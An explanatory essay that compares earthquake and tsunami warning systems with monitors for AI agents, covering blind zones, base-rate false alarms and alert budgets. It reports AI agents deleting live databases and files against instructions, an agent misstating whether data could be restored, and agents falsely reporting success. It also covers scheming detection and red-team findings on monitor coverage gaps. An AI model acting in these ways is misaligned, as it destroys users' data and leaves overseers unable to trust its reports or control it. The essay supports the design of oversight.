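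The people who most need an earthquake warning often cannot get one, because places close to the source have the strongest shaking and the least time to warn. Wald's summary, quoted by USGS, is that "substantive warning times occur primarily at relatively low shaking levels." In *Practical limitations of Earthquake Early Warning*, Wald (2020) wants the systems' promoters to be open about this limit, but does not conclude that the systems are worthless.

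McGuire and de Groot advise people in the blind zone to take cover as soon as they feel any shaking, without waiting for an alert. The weaker P-waves often give a few seconds of notice on their own.

### When the earthquake is the tsunami warning

Tsunami services usually have much longer, but a tsunami that starts next to the coast can also arrive before their warning. The magnitude 7.6 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula on January 1, 2024, moved the seabed near the shore. In the computer models described in *Noto Tsunami Arrived in Minutes*, the first waves reached Suzu, Wajima and two other towns within one to two minutes. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning about two minutes after the earthquake and upgraded it ten minutes later. The agency normally needs around three minutes for a first warning, so this one was faster than usual but still too late for the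 nearest towns.

Officially, the tsunami killed only two people. To find out why, *Massive geolocation data reveal evacuation behaviour during the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake* (Makinoshima, Sato and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 1.5 million location records from a smartphone app. In six of the ten coastal cities studied, people started moving inland two to three minutes after the earthquake, and in the other four after four to six minutes. After the 2011 earthquake, residents had taken roughly 14 to 34 minutes to leave.

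Timing alone can't show whether people were reacting to the shaking or to the warning, which came out at two minutes, but comparing the cities gives better evidence. In the six faster cities, where the ground shook much harder, 67% to 70% of trips in the first ten minutes were inland, compared with 55% to 62% in the other four. Makinoshima and colleagues concluded that people near the source responded mainly to the shaking and those farther away mainly to the warning.

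Future evacuations may not be as fast. Most families were together for the holiday, so fewer people lost time looking for relatives. The data also left out detailed movements near users' homes, so they mainly describe visitors. But practice seems to have helped too. Arab News Japan reported that after years of drills, all 90 residents of one district in Suzu, most of them elderly, reached high ground within five minutes.

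The Japan Meteorological Agency advises people on the coast to leave at once when it issues a tsunami warning, or when they feel strong shaking or weak shaking that lasts a long time. The shaking rule causes many unnecessary evacuations, because most earthquakes that people feel do not produce a dangerous tsunami. But it lets people near the source leave without waiting for a warning to be processed and delivered.

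Shaking is less useful for deciding when to return to the coast. In Toyama and Niigata, people began returning 20 to 100 minutes after the earthquake, while warnings were still in force. At Kanazawa, on the same coast, the highest wave came three hours after the earthquake.

### Agent actions that finish before the verdict

An agent's blind zone is the set of actions whose harm is done before anyone can act on the monitor's verdict. As in earthquake warning, the zone depends on how fast the monitor and the response are, as well as how fast the harm happens.

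Fortune (2025) reported one such case that July. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes to the project. It later wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". This account is weak evidence of the timing, because the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored.

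Felicia and colleagues cite the case as irreversible damage that followed a series of harmless-looking steps, but Lemkin did recover the data. Whether an alert can stop an action is a separate question from whether somebody can undo it afterwards. A deletion that takes seconds is in the blind zone of a monitor that needs a minute, even if a backup makes the loss temporary.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. An agent working for the company sent its hosting provider, Railway, a single request that deleted the live database and the backups stored with it, causing a 30-hour outage.

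Other destructive actions are slow enough to interrupt. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, stopping it after 10 seconds would have saved about 90% of them.

### Three ways to check one command

Suppose a monitor takes 3 seconds to recognize the danger in a destructive command, and a human reviewer takes another 60 seconds to respond to the alert. The table compares the options for a nine-second database deletion like the one at PocketOS and for a gradual deletion of 48,000 files.

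| | Database, one request | 48,000 files over 100 s | Cost in normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check before execution** | nothing lost | nothing lost | 3 s wait per checked action |
| **Check during the run, automatic stop** | probably all lost | about 1,400 files lost | work lost in mistaken stops |
| **Check during the run, human stop** | all lost | about 30,000 files lost | reviewer's time |
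| **Review the next day** | all lost | all lost | no delay to the run |

The automatic stop comes six seconds before the database deletion ends, but it probably doesn't help. Once the agent has sent the request, the hosting provider's computers carry it out, and shutting down the agent doesn't cancel it. The file deletion runs on the agent's own machine, so stopping the process saves the files that haven't been deleted yet.

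A review the next day can still find the cause, start the recovery and keep other agents from making the same mistake. It can also find harmful commands that an earlier check missed, since even a check before execution, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, lets some through.

### Why a lower threshold doesn't help

In the San Andreas scenario, San Francisco gained 40 seconds of warning from a lower threshold because there was time to spare and the system waited for less evidence. A lower threshold can't shorten the time it takes for waves to reach the first sensor or for a message to reach a phone.

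The Northridge reconstruction includes three alert thresholds. Phone apps alert users who can expect at least weak shaking, so the first alert would cover everyone within about 200 kilometers of the epicenter. Wireless Emergency Alerts require light shaking, which reduces that distance to about 72 kilometers, and Android's instruction to take cover requires moderate shaking, which reduces it to about 19. Northridge is within all three distances, but the alert arrives late there in each case. Lowering the threshold adds users farther away, who already had the most time before the shaking reached them.

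The same applies to an agent monitor. Suppose 1,000 runs include a command to delete a database, and 10 of those commands are harmful. Each deletion takes one second, and the monitor needs three seconds to judge a command. At a high threshold, the monitor flags 8 of the harmful commands and 20 harmless ones. At a low threshold, it flags all 10 harmful commands and 200 harmless ones. It saves no databases at either threshold, because each deletion finishes before the monitor can flag it. If the software held each command until the monitor had judged it, the high threshold would save 8 databases and the low one all 10, so the operator's choice of threshold would matter again.

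The cost-loss rule gives the same answer, because stopping the run inside the blind zone can no longer prevent the loss. However likely the harm is, stopping isn't justified unless the agent might go on to cause other harm.

A monitor could avoid this by raising the alert before the agent issues the command, but only if the agent's earlier steps look different from normal work. The text-pattern monitor in the StepShield tests often fired before onset, but it could not tell such steps from normal work. Lowering the threshold enough to catch a deletion in advance may mean stopping most agents that work with databases.

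### Faster sensors and automatic responses

Engineers can shrink the earthquake blind zone by putting instruments closer to faults, since each second saved takes 3.5 kilometers off the zone's radius. No station was within 10 kilometers of the Ridgecrest epicenter. Japan began using a new network of offshore instruments, N-net, in November 2024 (Okagaki, 2025, *National Progress Report*). As of 2020, the United States had no offshore sensors for this purpose, according to USGS, so an alert for a great earthquake off the Pacific Northwest would have had to wait for the seismic waves to reach land.

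The time seismic waves take to travel limits how much faster processing can help. At Northridge, the first waves needed 5 of the 6 seconds to reach the surface, so even instant processing would have saved only one second. A system can also save time by requiring data from fewer stations, but that makes alerts for nonexistent earthquakes, like the one for Carson City, more likely.

For an agent monitor, moving the sensor closer means reading each command as the agent issues it, instead of waiting for a log that arrives a minute later. This loses little work, but a monitor that judges a command before seeing its result has less evidence.

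An automatic response removes the five seconds that people need to react, which shrinks the blind zone's radius by another 17.5 kilometers. In McGuire and de Groot's scenario, the Los Angeles school district receives the alert at 7 seconds and immediately broadcasts an instruction to take cover. The broadcast saves time, but students still need time to follow it. Fully automatic systems, such as those that slow trains, also need time for the machinery to respond. Because nobody checks the alert first, every false one interrupts a class or delays a train. In the file-deletion example, the automatic stop saved nearly 29,000 more files than the human one, but it would also end a legitimate cleanup if the monitor flagged it by mistake.

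### Holding the action

Unlike seismologists, agent operators can delay the harmful event itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks tool calls for actions such as mass file deletion before the calls run. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains that this check has two stages. A fast filter that tends to block too much looks at each action first, and a slower model then reasons about only the actions the filter flags.

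Checking actions in two stages can save a lot of waiting. Suppose the filter takes half a second, the slower check takes 5 seconds, and the filter flags 5% of actions. A run with 100 checked actions would spend 75 seconds on checks, 50 on the filter and 25 on the slower check, compared with 500 seconds if all 100 went to the slower check.

Asking a person to approve each action takes longer than using a classifier and can be much less reliable. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands planted by the researchers, while the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic also found that users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The 3% could mean that most requests were harmless, but the planted commands show that people often approve dangerous ones.

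Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or many run at once. Some users respond by turning the checks off, so a hold that is too slow can end up providing no protection. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

### Limits that need no alert

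The classifier in that study still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Other protections work even if no monitor notices anything, much as a well-built house protects people who never receive an earthquake alert.

Permissions can prevent an agent from taking an action. After the Lemkin incident, Replit began automatically separating the databases that developers use for testing from the live ones. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that this would prevent such deletions "categorically". But someone with wider access then has to make legitimate changes to the live database. Sandboxing, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, also takes extra work. Anthropic calls it safe but high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability.

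Backups limit the loss to whatever changed since the last copy. With daily backups, a deletion at a random time destroys an average of 12 hours of work, and with hourly backups it destroys an average of 30 minutes. But backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS lost the copies stored with its database, and Botcrawl reports that the company at first had to use a three-month-old backup and reconstruct customer records from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which the backup reportedly failed and months of editing were lost.

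Restoring an old version can also erase good work. Replit's rollback feature reverses all later edits and database changes, including the user's own, according to a description quoted in The Stack. An operator who rolls back six hours to undo one bad command loses everything else from those six hours.

Making an action reversible gives a slow monitor more time. Railway restored the PocketOS data and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Under such a policy, a request to delete a database destroys the data after two days instead of within seconds. The live service may go down at once, but a reviewer who finds the request the next morning can still cancel the permanent deletion. The provider has to store unwanted data for two more days, and a customer with a legal duty to erase something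 has to wait.

A delay of that kind can't recover a leaked customer list or recall an email that someone has already read. The operator has to withhold permission for actions that nobody can undo, or check them first. Holding only those actions limits the added time. If 2 of the 100 actions in a run can't be undone, giving each the 5-second check adds 10 seconds to the run.

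## False alarms when harmful runs are rare

Checking actions before they run removes the time pressure on a monitor, but the monitor still has to pick out a few harmful runs from many harmless ones. Even if its error rates are low, most of its alerts can be false, because a small percentage of the harmless runs may outnumber all the harmful ones.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect is. It needs the base rate (b), which is the share of all runs that are harmful, along with the monitor's recall (r) and false positive rate (f). The result is the monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct:

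**precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)**

The top of the fraction is the share of runs that trigger a correct alert, and the bottom is the share that trigger any alert. The best all-round monitor in the StepShield tests had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. The table shows what those rates would mean for 100,000 runs.

| Harmful runs | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
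|---|---|---|---|
| **8,100 (8.1%)** | 7,727 | 5,146 | 60% |
| **1,000 (1%)** | 954 | 5,544 | 15% |
| **100 (0.1%)** | 95 | 5,594 | 1.7% |
| **10 (1 in 10,000)** | 9 or 10 | 5,599 | 0.17% |

Felicia and colleagues report the 60% figure themselves. They call a base rate of 8.1% conservative because other tests have found failure rates of 24% to 82%. But some of those tests gave agents risky or malicious tasks, and harmful runs are probably much rarer in ordinary work.

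An alert is evidence of harm at any base rate. It multiplies the odds of harm by r/f, which is 17 for this monitor, so when harm is rare, a flagged run is about 17 times as likely to be harmful as a run picked at random. Whether that justifies stopping the agent depends on the cost-loss ratio. If a $100 stop prevents a $10,000 loss, the ratio is 0.01. The monitor's alerts are then worth acting on when 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, even though 98% of the alerts are false, but not when 1 run in 10,000 is harmful.

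Reducing false positives improves precision far more than raising recall does. At a base rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise this monitor's precision only from 14.7% to 15.3%. The o4-mini judge in the same tests had lower recall (88%) but a false positive rate of 0.9%, which gives a precision of 50%. But the 0.9% comes from a single false alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, which would lower precision to 15%.

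If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with 95.4% recall can raise at most one false alarm in about 10,500 clean runs for half of its alerts to be correct. A tester would need to see no false alarms in about 31,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is that low.

### The older problem in computer security

Computer security researchers described this problem long before AI agents existed. Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office network that logs a million records a day and has two break-ins a day. Each break-in leaves traces in about 10 records, so only about 20 of the million records are signs of a break-in. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

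Axelsson also grouped the records into 100,000 events of 10 records each and considered a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. That rate produces about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The network has a single security officer, who probably has other duties.

The "fallacy" in the title is people's habit of ignoring the base rate. If a medical test is 99% accurate and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which surprises most people.

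Axelsson expected the false alarm problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more activity without a matching rise in break-ins. This may not apply to AI agents, because when the agents themselves cause the harm, running twice as many probably produces about twice as many harmful runs. Precision would then stay the same, but the number of alerts to review would double.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more than one alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when few users are hackers, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one alert from the StepShield monitor implies a 0.17% chance of harm. A second, equally informative and independent alert would raise this to 2.8%, and a third to 33%. But successive alerts about the same agent are rarely independent, and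 waiting for a third one takes time.

### Why test results look better than real traffic

Many published tests contain a far higher share of harmful cases than an operator would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. A hijacked agent is one that follows instructions an attacker has planted, for example in an email it reads.

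Abbasi and colleagues then calculated how several detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were attacked. One detector scored respectably, ranking a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. But it would flag 203 of every 1,000 sessions, and only 7.6% of those alerts would be correct, which is about 12 false alerts for every true one.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of flags were correct in its test of customer-service agents, largely because 87% of the runs had failed. It also calculates that a detector with 63% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The number of alerts per 1,000 runs would fall only from about 127 to 105, so an operator could not tell from the alert count that failures had become five times rarer.

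Bayes' rule can correct for a different base rate, but only if the detector's error rates stay the same, and they often don't. The first detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that were harder to tell from attacks. Its precision at a 2% attack rate could therefore range from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of harmless sessions. AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that they ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31.3% in another.

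An operator can measure false alarms on its own traffic, since harmless runs are plentiful, but reducing them may be harder. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), 39% to 58% of the alarms from mainstream monitors were for safe runs, and true and false alarms often had similar scores. When the scores are similar, raising the threshold removes true alarms along with false ones.

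### What OpenAI's monitor found and may have missed

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures for a monitor that watches the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agents saw, wrote and did. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor had checked tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI intends for behavior such as coherent scheming, in which the model makes a sustained, hidden effort to pursue its own ends.

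If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, no more than 1 run in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. At the StepShield monitor's false positive rate, the same traffic would have produced over 1.1 million false alarms, or about 7,500 a day. OpenAI's reviewers received about seven moderate alerts a day on average.

Those figures show that the monitor raised few alerts, which could mean that it is accurate or that it misses a lot. Suppose 500 of the alerts were for genuine misbehavior. If the monitor missed another 500 such runs, its recall was 50%, and if it missed 9,500, its recall was 5%. The published counts would be the same in both cases. Zero alerts at the top level are equally consistent with no scheming and with scheming that the monitor missed.

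OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice.

Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would give a fairer estimate, but the sample must be very large. If reviewers read 1,000 of 20 million unflagged runs and found nothing wrong, the rest could still include up to about 60,000 harmful runs. Showing with 95% confidence that there were fewer than 500 would require about 120,000 clean reviews. Measuring recall with planted attacks takes less work, but the result applies only to attacks like the planted ones.

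A monitor also misses any run that isn't sent to it. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI that summer. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring as it existed up to July 21. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. This doesn't directly contradict the 99.9%, which was for coding traffic in March. OpenAI was expanding the system at the time, and has told METR that it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards.

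Coverage limits a monitor's recall. If a monitor catches 95.4% of the harmful runs it checks but checks only 75% to 94% of all runs, it catches 72% to 90% of all harmful runs, assuming that harm is equally common in the runs it doesn't check.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system OpenAI had by October, which has four automated layers followed by human responders. In the first layer, activation probes look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. A model then reviews the run, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. These tests and audits could show how much the system misses.

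### Screening in two stages

The two-stage classifier in Claude Code's auto mode shows how layers change the error rates. Its fast first stage has instructions to err toward blocking, and its slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one flags. Anthropic measured the errors with and without the second stage:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls)** | 8.5% | 0.4% |
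| **Real overreaching actions missed (52 cases)** | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 cases)** | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic does not report how often checked actions are harmful. If 100 of every 100,000 checked actions were harmful, the first stage alone would catch 93 of them and block about 8,490 harmless actions, so 1.1% of its blocks would be correct. With both stages, the classifier would catch 83 and block about 400 harmless actions, so 17% of its blocks would be correct.

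In this example, the second stage prevents about 8,090 false blocks and lets through about 10 more harmful actions. It is worthwhile if a harmful action does less than about 800 times as much damage as a false block. That may not hold for deleting a live database, because the agent usually only has to retry after a false block. But blocks would be much more disruptive with the first stage alone, because a session would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions instead of 5,000.

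With 8.5% of harmless actions flagged, a second stage that takes 5 seconds adds an average of 0.4 seconds to each.

The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so it can't catch what the first stage misses, and it adds some misses of its own. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but too readily concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

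The first stage also has to pass doubtful cases to the second. The StepShield monitor that combined a rule list with an AI judge accepted the rule list's verdict, harmless or harmful, whenever its confidence was high. Those cases never reached the judge, so it couldn't correct the rule list's mistakes in them, and the combination did much worse than the judge alone.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier in response to attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. In August, it reported that the miss rate on those and similar attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. It gave no matching false positive rate, so the classifier may have become better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or it may only have become stricter.

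The same report says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could also produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much less favorable results from a test of 253 actions in sessions built from 128 scenarios. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. It therefore blocked both kinds at almost the same rate, so a block was no evidence that an action exceeded the agent's authority. Auto mode doesn't send every kind of action to its classifier, but the result was similar for the actions it did send. The scenarios deliberately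 varied the risk and reach of each task, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic, and Anthropic's rates don't apply to the scenarios.

A human reviewer is often the last stage, and humans also miss harmful runs and raise false alarms. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors gave at least a 50% chance of sabotage to 30 of 55 sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 honest ones. At these rates, if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only 1.6% of such flags would be correct.

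If reviewers with those error rates checked the StepShield monitor's alerts at a base rate of 1%, precision would rise only from 15% to 21%, and the reviewers would dismiss 45% of the correct alerts. Reviewers should do better with ordinary agent failures, such as a deleted database, because these are probably easier to recognize than hidden sabotage.

### When reviewers can read only so many alerts

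Reviewers have limited time, so an operator may set the threshold to match an alert budget, the number of alerts reviewers can handle. The structural baselines study recommends this method because most flags will be false at realistic failure rates.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, shows what different budgets would achieve for agents that wrongly report success. An agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani trained a simple detector on the wording of customer-service runs and flagged the runs with the highest scores. The reported rates imply that about 7% of the test runs were false successes, or 70 in every 1,000:

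| Runs flagged, per 1,000 | False successes found | Recall | Precision | Precision among the added runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 36 | 51% | 72% | 72% |
| **100** | 50 | 72% | 50% | 28% |
| **200** | 62 | 89% | 31% | 12% |

The last column matters most for choosing a budget. Reviewing 200 runs instead of 100 finds only 12 more false successes, so each added run has about a 12% chance of being one.

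Precision would be lower on real traffic. The test left out runs in which the agent admitted failure, which raised the share of false successes. If false successes made up 1% of runs instead of 7%, the threshold that gave 50% precision would give about 12%.

The detector takes about a thousandth of a second per run, while an AI judge takes 4 seconds. Advani reports that the best judge found only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs. But the judge's figures imply that about 45% of the test runs were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found at most 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. Comparing that 13% with the detector's 72% therefore exaggerates the gap. The detector still ranked runs better, scoring about 0.83 to the judge's 0.64 on a measure that doesn't depend on how common false successes are, where 0.5 is chance.

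An alert budget can conflict with the cost-loss rule. Suppose a review costs $10 and catching a false success saves $100, for a cost-loss ratio of 10%. Going from 100 reviews to 200 would cost another $1,000 and save about $1,200 more, so the extra reviews are worth doing. But a team with time for only 100 will skip them.

If catching a false success saved only $50, the ratio would be 20%, and the same extra reviews would cost $1,000 to save $600. A team with time for 200 reviews should leave some of that time unused. This would be easy to miss from the overall precision of 31%, which is above 20% even though the precision of the extra reviews is well below it.

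When every reviewer is busy, reading one more run means leaving another unread, so a review costs more than $10. A review budget can therefore be the right short-term choice. The runs just below the cutoff show the value of adding reviewers.

A fixed review budget works worst when harm suddenly becomes more common. If a faulty update raised false successes from 70 to 300 per 1,000 runs, a team reading 100 of those runs could find at most a third of the false successes. Under the cost-loss rule, the team would review more runs as harm became more common, provided the detector's probabilities stayed accurate.

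Limiting false alarms instead of total alerts avoids that problem, because true alerts don't count against the limit. But it can stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that warn of an agent's failure while it is still working, with false alarms limited to 10% of successful runs. The best result was 84% of failures caught, but in 25 of 48 tests the monitor never raised an alert. It sorted runs into a small number of risk levels, and successful runs reached the highest level so often that alerting at that level would have exceeded the limit. A monitor with finer scores could have flagged only the most suspicious of those runs and stayed within the limit.

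## Warning first and revising later: tsunamis and graded responses

A monitor with one threshold and one response has to be right the first time. Tsunami centers have more room for error because they can send a warning within minutes, then raise, lower or cancel it as they learn more. They also have several levels of warning, so an early message doesn't always have to call for a full evacuation.

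Tsunami warning centers issue warnings before anyone has measured a wave because wave measurements usually arrive last. Seismic waves reach instruments on land soon after an undersea earthquake, but the tsunami travels far more slowly and few sensors are in deep water to detect it. The Washington State Tsunami Program's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026) describes a network of 39 deep-ocean sensors, called DART buoys. A wave can take hours to reach the nearest one, and some buoys are out of service for months at a time.

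GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the American procedure in 2006. If an earthquake may have caused a tsunami nearby, the warning center issues a warning based on earthquake data alone. It then checks sea-level readings and cancels the warning if they show no tsunami.

### The first minutes

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) aims to issue a first tsunami warning within about three minutes of an earthquake. *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains that JMA can forecast wave heights this quickly because it has already simulated tsunamis for earthquakes of many sizes and locations. When an earthquake happens, software finds the closest match and gives the expected wave height and arrival time for each of 66 stretches of coast. JMA checks the forecast against about 220 sea-level stations and aims to update the warning after about 15 minutes.

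The two US centers took an average of 4.5 and 6.4 minutes to issue a bulletin in 2005, according to GAO. Their levels differ from Japan's:

| Level | Japan: expected wave | United States: expected wave |
|---|---|---|
| **Major warning** | over 3 m | no such level |
| **Warning** | over 1 m, up to 3 m | 3 feet (0.9 m) or more |
| **Advisory** | 0.2 to 1 m | 1 to 3 feet (0.3 to 0.9 m) |
| **Watch** | no such level | a tsunami is possible, stand by |

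In the United States, only a tsunami warning sets off phone alerts and sirens. An advisory mainly concerns boats and people on or near the water. The two differ in the size of the expected wave, and the public can't tell from either one how sure the warning center is.

### The first estimate in March 2011

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan struck at 14:46 on March 11, 2011. JMA issued its first tsunami warning three minutes later, based on an estimated magnitude of 7.9. It then published expected wave heights and raised them twice:

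| | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14:50** | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| **15:14** | over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| **15:31** | over 10 m | over 10 m | over 10 m |
| **Highest gauge reading** | at least 8.6 m | at least 8.5 m | at least 9.3 m |

The gauge readings are minimums because the tsunami damaged the gauges or washed them away. Water marks near one station in Iwate showed a height of about 16 meters.

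A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 45 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.9. JMA's fast method uses shaking with periods of up to about five seconds, and such shaking hardly increases above magnitude 8. JMA also saw no reason to doubt the estimate, because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area.

A slower and more accurate method should have corrected it after 15 minutes, but the shaking was too strong for most of the seismometers the method needed. JMA instead made the correction using data from a GPS buoy 10 kilometers off the coast of Iwate, which recorded a rapid rise in sea level at about 15:10. The estimated tsunami height for Iwate went from 3 meters to over 10 meters in 41 minutes. JMA arrived at a magnitude of 8.8 only later, about 50 minutes after the earthquake.

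It is uncertain how many people acted on the first figures. JMA says the low estimates may have made some people think the seawalls would hold, and may have delayed evacuation. Its announcements of the first small waves, including one of 0.2 meters, may also have persuaded people that the tsunami was minor. A disaster official in the coastal city of Iwaki told Reuters, in a story carried by Fortune (2016), that many residents couldn't hear the broadcasts and that many went back after the first wave to look around. We can't separate the effect of the low estimates from that of the power cuts that silenced some broadcasts using these officials' accounts alone.

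The power cuts made the low first estimate more dangerous, because some people who heard "3 meters" may never have heard the correction. People who hear an exact figure may also compare it with the height of the nearest seawall, which they could not do with a warning of a large tsunami of unknown size.

### Assuming the worst and leaving out the number

Under the system it introduced in March 2013, JMA checks whether its fast magnitude estimate could be too low. One check calculates how far the ground moved, and on the 2011 data it gives a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds, early enough to issue a warning within three minutes. If the fast estimate could be too low, JMA bases the first warning on the largest earthquake it considers possible in the area. That warning describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" or "High" and gives no height. JMA adds figures at around 15 minutes, when the analysis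 is more reliable.

JMA also reduced its height classes from eight to five and now announces the top of each class, so an estimate of 3.5 meters becomes "5 m". This change alone would not have been enough in 2011, because JMA would still have announced an estimate of 3 meters as "3 m", so the check on the magnitude matters more. If early waves are much smaller than expected while a warning is in force, JMA now says only that it is observing the tsunami.

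When a volcano near Tonga erupted in 2022 and caused a tsunami, the software at the U.S. National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska could not produce a bulletin without an earthquake magnitude, so the first bulletin listed a magnitude of 1.0. According to the Washington State Tsunami Program, this left officials unsure what had caused the tsunami and how to respond.

Working from the worst case will produce more warnings that turn out to be too strong. JMA accepts this because it can cancel an excessive warning later, whereas people who stayed put because a warning was too weak may have no time to evacuate when the correction arrives.

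### The Cape Mendocino warning of December 2024

On December 5, 2024, the United States had a large-scale tsunami over-warning. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California, and the National Tsunami Warning Center (2024) issued a warning five minutes later. The warning covered around 500 miles of coast, according to the NOAA Center for Tsunami Research's *Cape Mendocino, California Tsunami, December 5, 2024*, and went to at least 5.3 million people, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED (2025).

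| Time | |
|---|---|
| **10:44 a.m.** | earthquake |
| **10:49** | tsunami warning |
| **11:10** | wave expected at Fort Bragg |
| **11:20** | wave expected at Crescent City |
| **11:46** | 9-centimeter wave measured near Point Arena |
| **11:54** | warning canceled |
| **12:10** | wave expected at San Francisco |

The measurement comes from Musto (2024), *A ‘non-destructive’ tsunami was spotted after California’s earthquake*. Berkeley Science Review's *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* (2025) puts the waves at barely over 2 inches (about 5 centimeters).

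Two towns evacuated schools, San Francisco closed its zoo, and the Bay Area's BART trains stopped. Some people drove to the beach for a better view, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Northern California's rare tsunami warning* (2024). Berkeley cleared its marina and waterfront, according to its city manager's *2024 Tsunami Warning* (Buddenhagen, 2025).

Berkeley treated a precautionary warning as a forecast. The city's spokesperson told KQED that the message implied a wave of at least 3 feet at San Francisco by 12:10. State guidance said that such a wave could reach as far inland as 7th Street, so the city ordered people out of that area. The center had issued the warning before anyone had measured a wave, but because each US alert level stands for a wave height, any warning would have appeared to predict one.

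The phone alerts also went to whole counties because the centers' old software can't target only the flood zone. The Washington State Tsunami Program reports that millions of people outside the zone received them, and that the confusion led to needless evacuations and vehicle collisions.

The National Tsunami Warning Center canceled its warning after 65 minutes, before a wave was expected at San Francisco but 44 minutes after one was expected at Fort Bragg. The center had some reason to wait, because a later wave can be bigger than the first. Even so, its cancellation notice, *Public Tsunami Message Number 3* (2024), listed no wave observations.

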